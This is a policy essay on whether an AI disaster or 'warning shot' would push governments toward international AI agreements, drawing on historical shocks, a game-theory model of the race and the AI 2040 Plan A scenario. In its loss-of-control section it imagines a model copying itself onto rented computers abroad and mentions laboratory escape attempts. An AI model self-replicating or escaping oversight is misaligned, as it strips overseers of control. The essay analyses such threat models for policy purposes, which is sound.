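Britain's proposal is more modest. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the world might soon reach a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good purposes. Burnham suggested that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee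 had asked for in September (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

Burnham is acting as a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, preparing a proposal before the next policy window opens. The G20 is a reasonable forum because it includes the United States, China and Russia, is much smaller than the UN, and oversaw the banking reforms after 2008. Unlike Bessent, Burnham named loss of control as the danger.

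A compact of principles would be a 3 on the scale of outcomes. Human oversight should be easy to agree on, because Trump and Xi have each accepted some version of it. Disclosure of incidents would overlap with the US–China channel, and could help that channel by forcing governments to define an incident. Independent checks will be the hardest part, because they would mean letting outsiders examine the most valuable models in the world. Chinese experts already suspect that such examinations would be a cover for spying, and the American government won't yet tell its own public how it tests such models.

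## When a shock produces an agreement, and whether an AI incident would

Claude Mythos led to a dialogue and an incident channel, but the cyberattacks that followed led to no treaty. People who expect a worse incident to produce a stronger agreement need a reason to think governments would respond as they did to Chernobyl rather than as they did to COVID-19. The table lists the events that might have produced an agreement, followed by two cases with no shock. The last column gives each outcome's rating, from 1 (talks) to 5 (a binding treaty with verification).

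| Event | Prior expert work | Harm across borders | Clear cause | Ready institution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 4 years | None, but both sides feared it | Yes | No, only talks and drafts | Hotline (2), partial test ban (4) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Since the 1960s, with gaps | None | Yes | Yes | Guidelines (3) |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 11 years | Expected | Not until 1988 | Yes | Binding cuts in CFCs (4) |
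| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaties on warning and help (4) |
| SARS, 2003 | 8 years | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes | Binding duty to report (4) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Over 30 years | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bank standards (3), which countries made law |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 25 years | Very little | Yes | Yes | Non-binding plan (3) |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 17 years | Yes | No | Yes, but weak | Amended regulations (4), treaty not yet open for signature |
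| Claude Mythos, 2026 | 3 years | None | Yes | No | Talks (1), incident channel (2) |
| No shock: missile defence | 8 years | None | Does not apply | No | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (5) |
| No shock: climate | 38 years | Yes, but slow | Yes | Yes | Treaty with targets that countries set themselves (4) |

The years of expert work are approximate, since such work rarely has a clear beginning. Experts had prepared for the shocks that didn't produce agreements as well as those that did, so preparation alone can't explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Fukushima didn't. The institution can't explain it either, because the IAEA handled both. Harm across borders is a better explanation, but COVID-19 caused more of it than any other event in the table, and governments still struggled to agree afterwards. The dispute over the pandemic's cause might explain that, but governments agreed to halve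 CFC use six months before scientists explained the ozone hole.

How much governments had to give up predicts the results at least as well as any of these columns. They accepted reporting duties after Chernobyl and SARS but refused the costly standards proposed after Fukushima. The bank rules don't fit this pattern as well, because governments accepted them even though they were costly, but each government wanted its competitors' banks to bear the same costs. The cases are few and all famous, so nobody can say how much weight each condition deserves.

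### Three lists of conditions

Writers on AI have used cases like these to list the conditions under which a shock leads to an agreement. One list, drawn from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, covers international agreements of any kind and has five conditions: an institution that can bring governments together and supply expertise, unambiguous evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, political incentives that favour cooperation, and a solution that is ready to use. The incentives condition is nearly circular, because governments that gain from an agreement will usually reach one. The other four can be checked before an incident happens.

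Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House name four factors. Leaders have to frame the incident as a crisis that countries share. Someone whose authority others accept has to be able to act without the usual approvals. A route for turning decisions into action, such as a legal mandate or an international forum, has to exist already. The main players' interests have to stay aligned long enough to make the reforms last.

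One case is WannaCry, software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise, and the government later centralised how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no institution was responsible for the problem or had a plan for it.

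The strictest list comes from researchers who want work on superintelligence to stop. It has eight criteria:

- Likelihood: the event has to be plausible.
- Timing: it has to come early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- Vividness: it has to make an impression.
- Suddenness: people have to experience it as a single moment.
- Surprise: it has to go beyond what people already expected.
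- Attribution: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it has to turn people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- An available response: someone well placed has to have a policy ready.

The lists differ most over what counts as success. Suppose governments responded to an AI disaster by promising to warn each other about runaway systems, as they did for nuclear accidents in 1986. This would be a success on the first list, and Wilkinson and colleagues would probably accept it too, since they decline to say in advance what good governance would be. It would be a failure on the strictest list, because companies could keep building more powerful systems. That list also leaves out harm across borders, so a disaster in a single American city could meet all eight of its criteria but might give China no reason to sign an agreement.

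Wilkinson and colleagues go further than the other writers by claiming that rapid progress on global AI rules "may only become possible" once the consequences of doing nothing have become too severe. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its models. They call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to act before one happens.

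The claim is too strong as history. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed no disaster, and governments agreed to keep weapons out of Antarctica in 1959, and nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967, before either had caused one. The claim has held up better for AI. The paper came out in March 2026, a month before Mythos, and described a deadlock that only a shock then disturbed. But the shock had no victims, and talks and a channel followed. Mythos therefore suggests that governments will start talking without a disaster, but it doesn't show whether they will accept limits without one.

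All three lists include preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties before a crisis, in separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis that occurs. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added another group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before there was enough political support to adopt it. They also want governments to give their AI security institutes formal powers in a crisis, since most of these institutes can currently only test and advise.

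### Three possible incidents

None of the incidents that people most often imagine does well on every condition.

| | AI-aided pandemic | Attack on infrastructure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Very large | Possibly limited to one country | Perhaps none |
| Proof that AI was involved | Hard to get | Often possible | Usually clear |
| Likely target of blame | Terrorists, or the country where it began | The attackers or a rival state | The company |
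| Ready institution | WHO, for disease but not for AI | National cyber agencies | AI security institutes and an untested channel |
| Likely first response | Faster vaccines and checks on orders for DNA | Better defences, many of them using AI | Retraining the model |

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to help design a virus. The resulting pandemic would be sudden and horrifying, and it would affect every major power. But investigators would have to show that someone had made the virus, a question scientists still cannot settle for COVID-19, and then that AI had made a real difference. The best evidence would be the group's conversations with the model. The company might not have kept them, especially if its safeguards had failed to flag them as dangerous, and if it had kept them, it would have a reason to hide them. The group could also have split its questions among several companies'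 models, or downloaded a model and run it privately.

Even with proof, many people would conclude that the world needed more AI. Scientists would be using AI to design vaccines, and AI companies could argue that slowing them down would lead to more deaths. Governments might agree to screen DNA orders, which would be worth doing but wouldn't restrict AI development. They would also be busy with the pandemic, while AI companies would carry on because their work depends little on meeting in person.

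How much an attack on infrastructure disrupts ordinary life seems to matter more than how clever it is. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people abroad outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers rushed to buy petrol and the White House stepped in.

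If AI agents carried out an attack like this, investigators could often tell from the speed of the work or from the AI company's own records. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had played a part. Even an attack known to involve AI might not surprise anyone, because people have been hearing about such attacks for years. A hostile government might well be responsible for a serious attack, and the public would then be angry at that government rather than at AI.

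Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may find it easiest to coordinate on narrow technical crises in fields with respected experts. They also say comprehensive rules are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally. An infrastructure attack could be a narrow technical crisis of this kind but hurt some major powers more than others, a description WannaCry nearly fits. So it might lead to shared warnings and better defences, but probably not to limits on AI.

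In a loss-of-control incident, people would know that AI was the cause, and limiting AI would be an obvious remedy. For example, an American model might copy itself onto rented computers in several countries, and engineers might take two weeks to find and delete every copy. But if the copies had done little damage, there might be no pictures to show on the news, and Chinese officials could treat the event as an American company's mistake. Sceptics would also look for a careless human to blame, as they did with the British test in July 2026.

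In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) raise the deeper objection that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, so companies could blame the weakness and say that a smarter model would have behaved better. This argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If systems that escape clumsily appear several years before systems that escape for good, people may see a convincing series of near misses. If the gap is a few months, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right.

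Of the three, a loss-of-control incident is the most likely to lead governments to the right remedy, but the least likely to frighten them into adopting it. A pandemic would frighten them most, but could easily lead to an agreement about viruses rather than AI. An attack on infrastructure seems the most likely to produce an agreement soon, probably one resembling the Chernobyl conventions.

### Whether fear slows a race

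A shock could meet every condition on these lists and still fail if the two countries are locked in a race. The economist David Tan described such a race in a model that first appeared in December 2025. In its current version, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

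*Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the share of it that the follower gets, *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *D* is the loss each country suffers in a disaster, and *I* is what the leader spends. A disaster would hit both countries, so *(1 − π)D* appears in both payoffs and cancels when a country compares leading with following.

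Suppose that the leader wins the whole prize, which is worth 60, and that deployment costs 10. The chance of safety is one half, and each country loses 100 in a disaster. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower expects −50. A country therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 20 more if its rival deploys instead. If a terrible incident convinces both countries that they would each lose 1,000 in a disaster, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 20.

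Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With the numbers above, the region runs from 20 to 120 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when the loss is 1,000. A worse disaster widens the region without making any country stop. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back can hope to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

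Fear can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own systems are safer. If a country believes its system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, it gains an extra 10 by going first when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and an extra 100 when the loss would be 1,000. Tan notes that the heads of several American AI companies have given much the same reason for competing. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to do little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing the leader for unsafe deployment or making it share the prize.

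The result depends on the model's assumption that a country can lead or follow, but the two cannot agree to hold back together. If one waits, the other deploys and takes the same risk, so waiting makes neither safer. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both countries can hold back, and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, and that this race is already under way. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already building missile defences when they agreed to limit them.

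To see what difference a treaty makes, suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is worth 5 to each country and that racing brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A country that waits alone gets nothing from AI and faces the same danger from its rival. Under a treaty, both countries still get AI, but more slowly, and the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. Each loses *c* through inspections, delays and lost advantage. If *D* is the harm a disaster would do to each country, the payoffs are 5 − 0.1*D* for racing, −0.1*D* for waiting alone and 5 − 0.01*D* − *c* for a treaty. The table gives the results when *c* is 3.

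| | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 | −5 |
| Wait alone | −2 | −10 |
| Treaty | 1.8 | 1 |

Tan is right that the size of the loss from a disaster does not affect the choice between racing and waiting alone, since racing is better by 5 in both columns. But when the loss rises from 20 to 100, the treaty changes from 1.2 worse than racing to 6 better. A frightening incident may therefore be a very effective argument for a joint deal while giving no state a reason to stop alone.

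With these numbers, the treaty becomes the better choice once a disaster costs about 33, but both governments have to believe the cost is that high. If the incident persuades only the United States, China still prefers racing by a margin of 1.2, though the United States would then gain enough from a treaty to compensate China. The country in the lead also gives up more by signing. If *c* were 8 for the United States, it would sign only if it thought a disaster would cost at least 89.

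Preparation can lead states to prefer a treaty without expecting as severe a disaster. If experts had already found a cheap way to inspect data centres and *c* fell to 1.5, the treaty would beat racing even if a disaster meant a loss of only 20. But an incident might make AI look more valuable as well as more dangerous. If generals decided that winning the race was worth 12, and a treaty would keep that prize from both sides, racing would yield 2 even if a disaster meant a loss of 100, while the treaty would still yield 1.

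### Shocks that fail or backfire

Something like this happens when armed forces see what AI can do. About 80,000 American military personnel use Maven, a system that combines data from many sensors and suggests targets. Image recognition made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it about five times faster again. Sceptical operators reportedly came to accept such tools as they used them under pressure. In the first three months of 2026, Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots, and its General Staff says robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. A country that sees robots being destroyed instead of its soldiers being killed will probably want more robots, even though film of one hunting a person might horrify viewers.

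People also get used to things that change a little at a time. The cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this by showing climate data for a town to about 800 people. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures over several decades, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group. Follow-up experiments suggested that the lake data made people see a sudden change in what was a gradual trend.

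AI companies release slightly better models every few months, so the public sees something like the temperature graph. The first clumsy attempts by models to escape took place in laboratories and alarmed few people, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that slightly better attempts will likewise seem like old news. Dubey's results suggest that officials would notice more if testing institutes reported a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether any model can break into a well-defended network unaided. But the effect in the experiments was modest and was measured in a single session with a graph, and nobody knows whether it would last through years of such reports.

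People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident by directing their anger at one company or country. In experiments on American television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw a story about one poor person tended to hold that person responsible, while those who saw a report on poverty in general were more likely to blame society. Coverage of an AI disaster will probably start with a particular model, its maker and an engineer who missed a warning. Rival companies would be glad if the blame stayed on them. If the model were Chinese, American politicians might respond by speeding up the race against China.

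Misplaced blame does not always lead to less action. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could use a minor disaster caused by a weak AI system to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban. But the Iraq war is a discouraging example of a government acting on the wrong evidence.

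Finally, the shock may come too late. Even the Chernobyl conventions took five months, and the bank rules and the Montreal Protocol each took more than two years. If an incident occurred a year before AI systems became impossible to control, governments that moved as quickly as they did on ozone would reach agreement too late. By then, hospitals, banks and armies might also depend on the system that caused the incident. Switching it off would do immediate damage, so officials would be tempted to accept a quick repair and keep using it.

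### Hoping for harm

Some people will be tempted to want an AI disaster because it might make governments take AI risk seriously. A former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety has said he hoped for a warning shot, meaning something bad that AI had undeniably caused. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody could think a disaster that killed a thousand people would be worth it if it prevented extinction.

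A person who hopes for an AI disaster is accepting certain deaths for an uncertain chance of a treaty, which might not even limit AI. The victims would not have agreed to die for anyone's strategy. Nobody can choose the size of a disaster, and the historical record suggests that it might achieve nothing. Even COVID-19 did not lead governments to agree on limits for research that could start another pandemic.

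A campaigner who hopes for an incident also has less reason to help prevent one, and may be slow to report an easily fixed flaw. Officials who suspected this would have good reason to distrust the campaigner's later warnings. Deliberately causing an incident would be much worse, and people who write about preparing for warning shots explicitly reject it.

Preparing for a disaster doesn't mean wanting one, and Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable. Governments could also learn from capability demonstrations, as they did from Mythos, without anyone being hurt. The Mythos case doesn't prove that demonstrations can bring about a treaty, but after 2026 their record with AI is as good as that of real attacks.

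### Political will in *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is the most detailed recent attempt to imagine governments agreeing in time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July and its call for a deal between all the major powers. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction.

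In the scenario, governments don't take AI risk seriously for several years. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, according to the SmarterX company blog, but it changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the American military budget. AI is also disrupting jobs and strengthening cyberattacks, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*.

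In the scenario that *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, several "Mythos moments" then convince the American government that events are getting out of control. Analysts warn that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone, so the president proposes that both countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it has similar worries and because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The two governments then locate almost all of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect.

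This story combines the two routes, because repeated shocks persuade politicians and experts already have a plan. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. The story also fits the payoff example, in which fear cannot make either country stop alone but can make both want a deal.

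It assumes, however, that each Mythos moment adds to the effect of the last. The evidence on habituation suggests that later ones might have less effect, and the incidents of autumn 2026 did not produce another breakthrough in the talks. China has reason to accept a tie because it is behind, but a tie would end the United States' lead, and Trump has said he will accept no rule that does that.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that the scenario solves this problem. He told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Other countries have to behave realistically, but the scenario assumes that the United States acts wisely. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't take for granted the political change that the policy requires. A reader who commented on the announcement similarly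 noticed that American leaders in the scenario seem to have adopted the AI safety movement's view of the world by 2028. The reader also wondered why a frightened government would leave AI in private hands when voters dislike the companies and the law might allow the government to take them over.

These objections are fair, though they count more against Plan A as a forecast than as a proposal. The people who proposed Plan A are not optimistic either. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that they think a less cautious path, called Plan D, is the most likely, at 25 to 50 per cent.

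The timetable is also tight. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a government that began only after the 2028 election would have almost no time to spare. The AI Futures Project has made its case without waiting for a shock. According to Timewell, it published proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.
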